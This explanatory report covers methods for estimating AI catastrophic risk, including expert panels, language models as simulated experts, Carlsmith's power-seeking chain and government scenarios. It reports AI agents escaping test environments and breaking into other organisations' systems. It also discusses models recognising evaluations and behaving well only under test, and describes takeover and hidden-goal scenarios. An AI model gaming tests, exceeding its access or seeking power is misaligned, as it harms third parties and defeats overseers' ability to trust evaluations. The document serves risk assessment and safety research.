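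## How far can expert estimates be trusted?

Righetti's estimates for engineered viruses and SaferAI's for ransomware both depend on quantities that nobody has measured, such as how many people would attempt an attack if AI made it easier. Jackson and colleagues explain why other sources of data are inadequate. Capability evaluations cover only the hazard. Incident records are selective, and the common databases of software flaws typically don't record whether AI played a part. The shortage will probably get worse, because once most criminals use AI, there will be few attacks without it from which to estimate a baseline. So assessors ask experts, who also struggle when they have no data to start from.

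Companies often estimate risks informally, by having a project team score each one for likelihood and impact. Murphy and Matthews (2026) argue in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* that such scores tend to be too low, because a high score can delay a launch. The first number anyone mentions also tends to anchor the rest. They propose scoring 64 observable factors instead, such as whether anyone has tested the system for bias. That makes the scores easier to check, but the factors describe a company's own use of AI, so an assessor can't use them to estimate how many criminals would attack a power grid.

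### How Delphi and IDEA work

Structured procedures try to reduce these biases. RAND developed the best-known one, the Delphi method, in the 1950s. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, describe the usual steps:

1. The experts read the same briefing, and each privately writes down an estimate and the reasons for it.
2. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the estimates and arguments, including the reasons behind unusual answers.
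3. The experts privately revise their estimates, and the process repeats until the answers settle.

The facilitator then combines the final answers, for example by taking the mean. The experts can't copy each other's first estimates because these are private, and the anonymous summary hides which arguments came from prominent colleagues.

IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", has two rounds of private estimates with a discussion between them. Each expert gives a best guess, a range and her confidence in that range, the same inputs SaferAI's simulation uses. For example, she might put the chance that crews fail to restore power on the day of an attack at 15%, with a range of 5% to 40%, and be 80% confident in that range. Experts who choose their own level of confidence should make fewer systematic errors than those who must give a range for a fixed level, such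 as 90%.

Here is how five experts might answer that question about the repair crews (all numbers invented):

| Expert | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% |
| B | 15% | 20% |
| C | 15% | 25% |
| D | 20% | 30% |
| E | 70% | 55% |
| Median | 15% | 25% |
| Mean | 26% | 30% |

Expert E knows that the attackers could also disable the phone system that dispatches the crews, which the others had not considered. Averaging the first answers would have left this out. The choice of average also matters, since in this example one expert's answer makes the first-round mean almost twice the median.

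The gap between the highest and lowest answers shrinks from 60 to 35 percentage points, but that does not show the new estimate is better. If E were persuasive but wrong about the phones, the five would have converged in the same way. Agreement after a discussion is evidence that the experts understood the question and each other's arguments, but much weaker evidence that they are right.

The procedure is also slow and expensive. According to Lorenz and Fritz, three rounds typically take three to four months, and some experts charge several hundred dollars an hour. A risk assessment of five American nuclear plants, published in 1990, took several hundred experts and several years. AI developers could release a new model before a panel has finished assessing the old one.

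### The study of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method to compare 24 AI risks, ranging from discrimination and toxic content to cyberattacks and AI systems that pursue their own goals. They recruited experts through direct invitations, recommendations from other participants, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. Of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or through recommendations, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The full panel of 272 came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

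The experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among the five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it could cause in the five years to September 2030. They did this for two futures. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their existing practices without adding measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to address those risks.

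Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years. These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities of AI systems | 21.5% (16.9% to 26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%) | 12% |
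| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1% to 24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%) | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% (8.9% to 18.1%) | Between 5% and 10% |

The intervals measure how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how uncertain the catastrophes are.

With mitigations, the estimated chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% for five risks: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). It was at least 5% for all 24 risks. The two highest figures fell by almost half, which suggests the experts thought ordinary precautions were worthwhile. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately described the mitigations in one sentence, so each expert could imagine a different set, and the figures don't estimate what any particular policy would achieve. They also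 point out that the risks with the highest ratings had the most room to fall.

The experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. "Information" includes publishing, telecommunications and data processing. The study put utilities in the same sector as shops, transport and warehouses, so an official responsible for the power grid can't tell how vulnerable the experts thought it was.

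### What does a 10% answer mean?

The 21.5% estimate for dangerous capabilities covers more than the chance that a million people die. The severity scale included ten kinds of harm, and its catastrophic level also covered economic collapse, a total surveillance state and the global collapse of democracy. Two experts could both answer 20% while one was thinking of a pandemic and the other of a dictatorship. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these outcomes may not be equally bad, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be as severe as 100 million deaths rather than 1 million.

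Separate small harms also add up on this scale. One participant wrote that it would be hard to keep losses from AI discrimination below $20 billion a year with pragmatic measures. Five years of such losses would reach the $100 billion threshold, spread across many decisions about jobs, loans and insurance. That would be a serious harm, but a government would prepare for it very differently than for a three-week power cut.

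The averages can hide deep disagreement. Saeri and colleagues report means, but they say that experts diverged sharply on the probability of catastrophe. If eight of ten experts answered 5% and two answered 60% (again, invented numbers), the mean would be 16%, which is not close to anyone's answer.

The experts did not estimate the probability that at least one of the 18 catastrophes would happen, and it can't be calculated from their separate estimates alone. If each had exactly a 10% chance, the combined probability would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%, if they were independent, but only 10% if they always happened together. Several of the categories also overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both of the top two risks.

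The estimates also depend on who answered. People who think AI risks are minor seem less likely to nominate themselves for a study of AI risks, or to complete three rounds of it. Experts rated severity only within their own specialities, where Saeri and colleagues think their concern may be unusually high. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, so comparing risks partly means comparing different groups of people. About 79% of the sample came from Europe or North America. Most of these problems probably push the estimates up, but nobody knows by how much.

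One question avoids the problem of different raters because all the experts could choose up to three top concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 27% of the experts, which supports that risk's high position in the severity ratings. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked twentieth by severity.

*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, MIT's summary page for a study by Saeri and colleagues, argues that most risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and require action. The estimate is too imprecise to support that conclusion. In the paper, Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of what experts believe, not calibrated frequencies. They found them consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but forecasts of 2% and 20% would both be that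 close to a 10% estimate. The study gives good reason to look closely at weapons and cyberattacks, but it can't establish whether the risk is above or below a particular limit.

### The cyber panel

Murray and colleagues asked much narrower questions for their model of ransomware attacks on small companies. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part. Using a version of IDEA, the experts estimated inputs such as the number of criminal groups and the chance of getting into a network, for AI systems at five levels of ability. Estimating ten inputs at five levels would have required 50 sets of estimates and reasons from each expert, so the researchers skipped steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI. Superforecasters led the online discussion between the two rounds.

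The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. If a step succeeds half the time without AI, AI can at most double that probability, but the number of attackers has no such limit. The disagreement still affects the final risk estimate. In an invented example, if estimates of a probability range from 50% to 70%, the highest implies 1.4 times as much damage as the lowest. If estimates of the number of groups range from 12 to 60, the highest implies five times as much. The experts also disagreed more about quantities when the imagined AI was more capable, which is when a government most needs the estimate.

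Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts whose answers were far from the group average gave wider ranges, as they might if they knew their colleagues disagreed. The correlation averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some experts adjusted their confidence sensibly, while others may have been consistently too sure or too unsure. The test doesn't show who was right, since the whole group could be far from the truth. Some answers had simpler problems. One expert's estimate with AI was only a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had ignored the baseline, and another expert gave the same number for every level of AI.

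A nine-person panel's estimate depends heavily on who accepts the invitation. In an earlier study led by Murray, two human panels estimated the chance that attackers using AI would succeed in developing malicious software. Lorenz and Fritz calculate that the panels' answers differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. Without AI the chance was 25%, so a gap that size can determine whether the increase from AI looks small or large.

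### Language models as simulated experts

SaferAI's nine scenarios needed thousands of estimates, far too many for nine busy people to make. Murray and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as each of five invented professionals. They used a single round because a second didn't noticeably improve the answers, and a human expert checked for implausible results. They had first tested the approach in four ways, one of which was to see whether the model could predict, from a description of a hacking exercise, how long the fastest human team had taken to complete it.

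The ransomware scenario allowed a direct comparison between panels of human and simulated experts. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70%. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less uplift from a more capable AI than from a weaker one, which makes no sense because the more capable AI was assumed to be able to do everything the weaker one could.

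Lorenz and Fritz repeated the exercise with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, and found that some of the disagreement in their own results came from the wording. When asked about the ransom, four of the five simulated experts on each panel started from $165,000, the average over all successful attacks, but Lorenz and Fritz had meant the average among victims who pay, which is $550,000. After they reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers were within 6% of the human median. A similar misreading might explain part of the original gap, but not the gap in estimates of the number of attackers. For that number, Claude Opus 4.1 predicted a larger increase than the humans did for the more capable AI systems, so language models do not always give low estimates.

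The simulated experts' estimates depended less on their invented profiles than on the language model used. In the first round, estimates from different profiles on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points, while estimates from the same profile on different models differed by 4.8. After the simulated experts had seen a summary of one another's answers, the gap between profiles shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Five profiles on one model are therefore more like one expert asked five times than a panel, and their agreement is very weak evidence that they are right. Disagreement between models from different companies is a better measure of uncertainty.

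Some of the estimates can be checked. Lorenz and Fritz hid an AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the simulated panel to estimate it from the scores of other agents. The two leading models were wrong by only about 4.5 to 6 points on average, but the ranges they gave contained the true score in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. This is evidence that language models can estimate well when there are many similar cases to compare, but nobody has a list of such cases for the number of criminal groups that a future AI system will attract.

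Letting different models deliberate does not reliably improve accuracy. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), Google's Gemini alone forecast events more accurately than a group of models deliberating together, and about as well as the market. But Google's model was the least accurate at monitoring AI systems for sabotage, so an assessor can't rely on one model for everything. Gemini's forecasting result is also better than earlier ones for AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters outperformed bots in four quarterly comparisons from 2024 and 2025, although one of the differences could have been due to chance.

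Using AI to estimate the danger of AI is circular. In SaferAI's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stood in for the experts, and its Cybench score helped define the "late 2025" AI whose effects it was estimating. If a language model fails to identify a way criminals could use it, its estimates will omit that use too. Jackson and colleagues also worry that more capable systems may recognise when they are part of an evaluation and bias their answers. A system that favoured its own release would have a reason to give low estimates. There is no evidence that this happened in the ransomware study, where the low estimates resembled those of the more cautious humans, but such bias would be hard to detect from the numbers alone.

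The case for using simulated experts anyway is mostly practical. Few people understand both AI and cyberattacks, let alone AI and virology, and they can't spend months on a panel every time a company releases a model. A simulated panel can repeat the exercise whenever the evidence changes. Lorenz and Fritz did this with an older study of melting ice sheets and rising seas. When they added observations from after the original panel met, GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11% to 28%. The gap of 16.6 points also shows that human panels are not a perfect standard either.

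Jackson and colleagues favour combining automated estimates with human oversight, partly because officials may not accept numbers from a machine. Because human experts are scarce, it would be sensible to use models from several developers for most of the probabilities and have the experts estimate the quantities, where disagreements are largest and matter most.

### Specialists and trained forecasters

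Experts who know a subject may still be bad at assigning probabilities. A well-calibrated forecaster's 10% predictions come true about one time in ten, and checking whether someone meets this standard takes many scored predictions. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 specialists and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the results for the first 38 questions with known answers.

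Specialists working within their own fields were about as accurate overall as superforecasters. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
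| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

All four mistakes stem from the same faster-than-expected progress, so they are not independent. Forecasters do not always underestimate technology, however, as both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

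Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual. Individuals failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that current trends continue, and even the medians did not clearly beat the second. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen. This is a serious problem for judging forecasts of catastrophic risk, because someone who always predicts no catastrophe will have an excellent record until one happens.

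The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a larger group of experts regularly. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A government that consulted only one expert, even a careful one, would therefore miss about half of that variation. Question wording has caused trouble here too. According to comments under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it revised its report after a critic found an error in how it had presented a question about other people's predictions.

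Forecasts of AI progress also matter for the cyber models. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts with results at the end of that year. The forecasts were close on most benchmarks, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, one of the two benchmarks behind SaferAI's estimates. One likely reason is that forecasters considered Cybench a hard test and did not extrapolate the existing trend. An assessor who used such a forecast to plan for next year's attacks would assume too weak an AI system, even if the experts correctly judged how each level of ability would affect crime.

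In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100 were all close to zero. The forecasters who had been right about hydrogen prices and benchmark scores were as divided about AI catastrophe as everyone else, so governments could not use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term estimates to believe.

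## Do the methods work for loss of control and for gradual harm?

SaferAI's formula starts with the number of attackers, and its baseline comes from attacks that have already happened. Neither is available for loss of control, where an AI system acts against people's intentions and they can't stop or correct it. Murray and colleagues want their method to cover loss of control too, but note that it has no baseline. Nobody can lose control of an AI system in a world without AI, so all of the risk counts as uplift.

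An analyst could try counting copies of the AI system instead of attackers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company runs a million copies, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of breaking into other computers. If the copies behave independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one breaks in during a given year, and the staff can learn from the incident. But the copies share their training, so there might instead be a one-in-a-million chance that training gave all of them a goal that leads them to break in together. The expected number of break-ins is one a year in both cases, but only the second case could be a catastrophe.

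Another difficulty is that analysts may miss some pathways to harm. Models of this kind normally include a term for these pathways, but Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. This is a small simplification for ransomware, because investigators have already seen the routes criminals usually take, but for loss of control the missing pathways could account for most of the risk.

### Carlsmith's six steps

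A well-known early estimate breaks an argument into steps, so it needs neither attackers nor baselines. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated how likely AI systems were to permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as hacking or military strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people. Since power helps with almost any objective, a system with a badly chosen objective could have a reason to seek it.

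He gave each step a probability on the assumption that all the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
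| 4. Some systems in use seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, which drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, without giving new probabilities for the steps. Small increases compound as they do across the stages of a cyberattack, so raising each of the first five probabilities by 15% of its value (from 40% to 46%, for example) doubles the product. A reader who thinks AI progress since 2021 has made the first two steps certain gets about 10% by multiplying the other four.

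When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the steps, his estimate ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, which he gave as a reason not to put much weight on the numbers. Rohin Shah, in the Alignment Newsletter, got 3% before looking at Carlsmith's figures and later thought 4% was closer. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Shah used the same six steps.

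### Are such estimates too low?

One objection is that long chains push estimates down. People hesitate to give very high probabilities, so every extra step lowers the product. Someone who never goes above 80% can't get more than 41% from four steps, 26% from six or 13% from nine. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened. At step 5, the reader has to picture a world where AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage despite everyone's efforts to prevent it, and anyone who forgets this will probably give too low a number.

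Carlsmith knew about these biases and tried a version with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. This is a weak check, since he was used to the longer version and tried to keep his numbers consistent. But he also makes a good point in defence of long chains. Some disasters have many preconditions, and people can overlook how many there are when they answer a single question.

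The objection that the chain omits other routes is harder to answer, because it holds even if the probabilities are accurate. Carlsmith accepts that the product of his probabilities is a lower bound. Researchers might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without the strong incentives in step 2. A takeover through persuasion and economic pressure might never cause $1 trillion of visible damage, so it would fail step 4 even though the outcome would be the same. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit his steps. He leaves out people who use AI to seize power and AI failures that are catastrophic without any power-seeking.

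Some critics, including the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, would reverse the argument and ask what has to go right for humanity to survive. This can greatly change the estimate of anyone who hesitates to give a step a probability above 80%. If catastrophe requires four steps at 80% each, its probability is 41%, but if survival requires four steps at 80% each, the probability of catastrophe is 59%. Consistent probabilities would give the same answer either way, but people's guesses about unprecedented events are rarely that consistent.

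Carlsmith also had reasons to suspect that his estimate was too high. His story about the future was very specific, and he thought such stories usually turn out wrong. Most of the people he discussed it with were already worried about AI. The known omissions make the figure too low as a total for AI catastrophe, but it could still be too high for the one route it describes.

### The 2023 model

In 2023, a team of modellers turned the six steps into an interactive model. Users set each probability with a slider and could compare their answers with those of experts who had reviewed Carlsmith's argument. They could also give weight to more general considerations, such as how often past predictions of catastrophe had been wrong.

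The reviewers disagreed so much that the team let each probability vary over a range. When the team started from Carlsmith's numbers and widened the ranges, the median result fell from 5% to below 1%. This doesn't mean the risk is lower, because the right figure for the chance of the disaster is the mean, which hardly moved in the team's model. In an invented example, a disaster needs two steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their median is 9%, but their mean is 25%, the same as if each step had a probability of 50%.

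If the team had modelled a chain of steps to safety, wider ranges would have raised the median risk. An explicit model helps catch this sort of error, but it can't supply the missing evidence about the steps, so the answer still depends on whose probabilities the user enters.

### Maps without probabilities

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes six catastrophic risks along seven dimensions and includes a flowchart from hazard to harm for each. It does not include probabilities. Two of the six risks are sudden loss of control and gradual loss of control.

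| Dimension | What it describes | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether anyone means to cause harm | Variable | Unintentional |
| Competency | Whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful | Competent | Variable |
| Entity | Whether humans, AI or both cause the harm | AI | Variable |
| Polarity | One agent or several interacting | One | Several |
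| Linearity | A simple chain, or feedback and cascades | Linear | Non-linear |
| Reach | Whether the harm spreads to people outside the activity | Internalised | Internalised |
| Order | A direct effect or a knock-on effect | Direct | Variable |

The table makes the contrast clear, and Chin uses it to suggest countermeasures, including techniques such as STPA for non-linear risks. But the labels are subjective, as he acknowledges. He lists gradual loss of control as "competent" and direct in his summary table, but describes both dimensions as variable in his detailed discussion. "Internalised" is also a strange label for human extinction, which would kill people who had nothing to do with AI.

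Chin's pathway for sudden loss of control comes from a work of fiction. Developers build a superintelligent AI, which creates biological weapons and drones and uses them to wipe out humanity. Chin puts most of the countermeasures at the start of the path, such as halting development when AI systems approach dangerous levels of automated research. He observes that people who worry about this scenario rarely spell out the physical steps, because they see catastrophe as the default result of building such a system.

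In the gradual pathway, capable AI systems spread through the economy and replace human workers. People can no longer earn enough to meet their basic needs, and they lose their autonomy. Intervening at the start is difficult because the hazard is AI that is good at many kinds of work, and most people want such AI. Chin therefore focuses on later measures, such as managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

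These maps show where someone could intervene, but an official can't use them to decide which measure to fund first, because each map covers only one scenario and Chin assigns no likelihoods or severities.

### Harm that accumulates

Chin's two pathways resemble the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative catastrophes. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event such as an AI takeover. In an accumulative one, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse.

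Event trees suit decisive catastrophes better than gradual harm. Gradual harm may have no clear starting event, and the probabilities change as it accumulates. Suppose an electricity company hands more and more decisions to AI agents, and its engineers slowly forget how to run the grid by hand. Using invented numbers, say there is a 10% chance of a serious fault each year. In the first year, 1% of such faults would lead to a three-week power cut, and this share doubles every two years as the engineers lose their skills.

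The chance of a long power cut is then 0.1% in the first year and 3.2% in the eleventh. An event tree's estimate from the first year would be correct at the time but 32 times too low ten years later, although nothing in between looked like the start of a disaster. An ordinary storm might eventually trigger the power cut.

Chin's historical comparison, the "flash crash" of May 2010, has the same structure. Traders had spent years handing their work to algorithms, and then almost $1 trillion of value vanished from the American stock market in minutes. The case shows how a sudden failure can follow slow change, but prices soon rebounded, so it doesn't show how a society might lose control permanently.

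An analyst could use a model that tracks quantities over time, such as the number of engineers who can still operate the grid. But she would have to estimate how fast each quantity changes and how it affects the others, and data on those effects are scarce. She would also need to decide what counts as harm. Deaths and dollars are poor measures of lost autonomy, and people might disagree for years about whether they had lost control. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse risks whose effects cascade over time, such as disruption of the labour market.

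### How a developer arrives at "low"

Developers have to judge the risk of loss of control before they release a model, and they often express the result in words. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low for the model it introduced in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which has two versions with different safeguards. This was an update to earlier work, or a "delta", as Mowshowitz (2026) calls it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

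The underlying argument is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August. It concerns misalignment, which is when a model's goals or behaviour differ from what its developer intended. Anthropic's main claims are roughly these:

- The models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly.
- The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about will probably do little harm.
- Severe misalignment that nobody has noticed, and that affects the model in all situations, is very unlikely.
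- Unnoticed misalignment that appears only in certain situations will probably do little harm.
- Safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment, or from the kind that appears only in certain situations. They are only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from unnoticed misalignment that affects the model everywhere.

Anthropic supports the claim about severe, unnoticed misalignment with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, an examination of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Two of the four support only the conclusion "somewhat unlikely". All four together could justify "very unlikely", but only if they don't all share the same weakness.

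A model that recognises tests could make their results less informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experience with earlier models suggests a 10% chance that a new model has hidden misalignment. If the tests would catch the misalignment 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm, a clean result lowers that chance to about 2%. If a misaligned model usually notices the tests and behaves well during them, so that the tests would catch the misalignment only 20% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 8%.

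Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during its tests. In 43% of the transcripts, an AI judge found that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a choice it made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. These figures are in cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post that criticises Anthropic for saying little about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. This is a good objection because readers need that information to judge how strong the evidence from a clean test result is. Anthropic's August report does list test awareness among its limitations, along with the possibility that dangerous abilities or tendencies might appear suddenly in larger models.

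In April, Anthropic rated the risk very low, though higher than for previous models. In June, it corrected the summary of another assessment, which had given the risk as "low" where the main text had "very low" (Anthropic, 2026). In its August report, Anthropic raised the rating to "low" (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). It later attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The September *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic, 2026) kept the August rating.

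Greater uncertainty can be a good reason to raise a rating. In an invented example, an assessor who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% now thinks there is one chance in ten that it is really 5%. Her overall estimate should rise to about 0.6%. But without numbers, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether a change from "very low" to "low" means that the estimate rose by half or tenfold. On the other hand, a precise percentage would suggest knowledge that Anthropic doesn't have. Publishing the chain of claims also lets critics dispute one claim at a time, as they could with the assumptions of the Reactor Safety Study.

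### Learning from near misses

Near misses can supply some of the missing data. To estimate how often disasters will happen, an analyst can multiply the rate at which AI systems take harmful actions that people contain in time by the chance that such an incident would grow into a disaster. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This led Anthropic to search its own records, as the company explains in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

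Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

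The rate depends heavily on which transcripts an analyst counts. Three incidents in 141,000 is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The larger search covered many tasks that had nothing to do with hacking, so its rate is a poor guide to what a model does when it is trying to break into a computer and has internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or about one in five.

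None of these figures is a rate for ordinary use. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and in the four incidents their instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access. The scan may also have missed cases. It found all four known incidents, but a scan that misses 30% of incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time.

The chance that a near miss grows into a disaster is much harder to estimate. With an invented rate of five near misses a year, the yearly risk is about 0.5% if one in 1,000 becomes a disaster, and about 10% if one in 50 does. Understanding what causes near misses can help narrow the estimate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, motivated reasoning by the models, and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Better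 security would make similar incidents less frequent, but a willingness to do harm could show up in other settings. These causes also differ from the pursuit of lasting power in Carlsmith's argument, so the incidents are better evidence about reckless behaviour than about a planned takeover.

Near misses are little help in assessing gradual harm, because there may be no moment when people narrowly avoid a disaster. An electricity company could instead test every year how many of its engineers can still run the grid without AI.

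## How are disaster scenarios written, and can losses be estimated from them?

A scenario is a described course of events. For example, an electricity company that wants to test whether its engineers can run the grid without AI needs a scenario that specifies which systems have failed, what still works and how much time the engineers have. Koessler and Schuett recommend that AI developers use scenarios to discover risks. They value reasoning forward in this way because an analyst who starts from the present and repeatedly asks what might happen next can arrive at a disaster that nobody would have put at the top of a fault tree.

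People use scenarios in three main ways. Governments compare several futures to see how a policy would fare in each, forecasters describe one future in detail to see whether its events fit together, and companies rehearse their response to a disaster. None of these uses requires probabilities. But an insurer estimating the average yearly cost of disasters also needs to know how often they happen, which a scenario doesn't provide.

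### Five worlds in 2030

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures that civil servants can use to test their policies. The method comes from the earlier *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, which the office made with more than 70 experts in 2023 and published in 2025.

The team first chose five driving forces, factors that were both very important for the future of AI and very uncertain: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate. For each factor, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gives 2^5, or 32, combinations.

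The team then compared the outcomes in pairs and discarded combinations that made no sense. Ruling out one pair of outcomes removes 8 of the 32 combinations, because the other three factors can combine in eight ways. Thirteen combinations remained, and the experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

For the 2026 set, the Government Office for Science added job losses as a sixth factor, scored every factor from 1 to 5, and rewrote all five stories.

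| World | What AI can do by 2030 | Security | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Defences contain most harm | Losses stay within certain sectors and roles |
| Open Frontier | As in Slow Burn | Attackers usually outpace defenders, and some AI systems escape control | Significant layoffs in the most exposed sectors |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Shared international standards keep systems mostly secure | Overall unemployment stays stable |
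| Transformation Economy | As in Augmented Growth | Systems are generally safe, but serious misuse continues | Unemployment reaches recession levels |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI systems with hidden goals have significant control over critical systems | Widespread losses |

Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability, but Slow Burn scores 4 for security and Open Frontier only 2. In Open Frontier, anyone can download models almost as good as the best ones and remove their safeguards. Slower AI progress would therefore not make the power grid safer in Open Frontier.

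The office deliberately gave no probabilities. The experts voted for variety rather than likelihood, so each world can't be assumed to have a 20% chance. The worlds can also overlap, or one can turn into another. All five leave out new action by the UK government so that officials can add a policy and consider what would change.

Discarding combinations that seem incoherent can exclude possible futures, because the team judges coherence by its own beliefs. The stories are generally based on the assumption that people use AI more as it becomes more capable. The office concedes that people could make little use of very capable AI if laws, costs or distrust got in the way, but none of the five worlds describes this.

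The worlds are also too broad for planning the response to a particular disaster. In Take-Off, AI systems pursue goals that could cause "severe harm", but the story doesn't specify how many people die or how long the power is off. The office encourages departments to write narrower stories for their own areas. An energy official could start from Open Frontier, where AI systems can run cyberattacks that last for weeks, and work out how such an attack would affect a particular region's substations.

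### One future in detail

*AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes a single future in chronological detail. A fictional American company uses its AI systems to speed up its own research, and by late 2027 the systems are far better than people at that research. The story has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing against China, and the AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and regains control of them.

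A detailed story forces its writers to answer questions that broad descriptions of possible worlds can leave open, such as who notices that an AI system is lying, whom that person tells, and why the company does or doesn't stop. A critic can then dispute a particular answer.

After publication, the authors came to expect events to take longer than in the story. Even if AI systems did overtake human AI researchers by late 2027, that would confirm only an early part of the story. It wouldn't show that the systems would then deceive their developers, or that either ending would follow.

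### Why detail is persuasive

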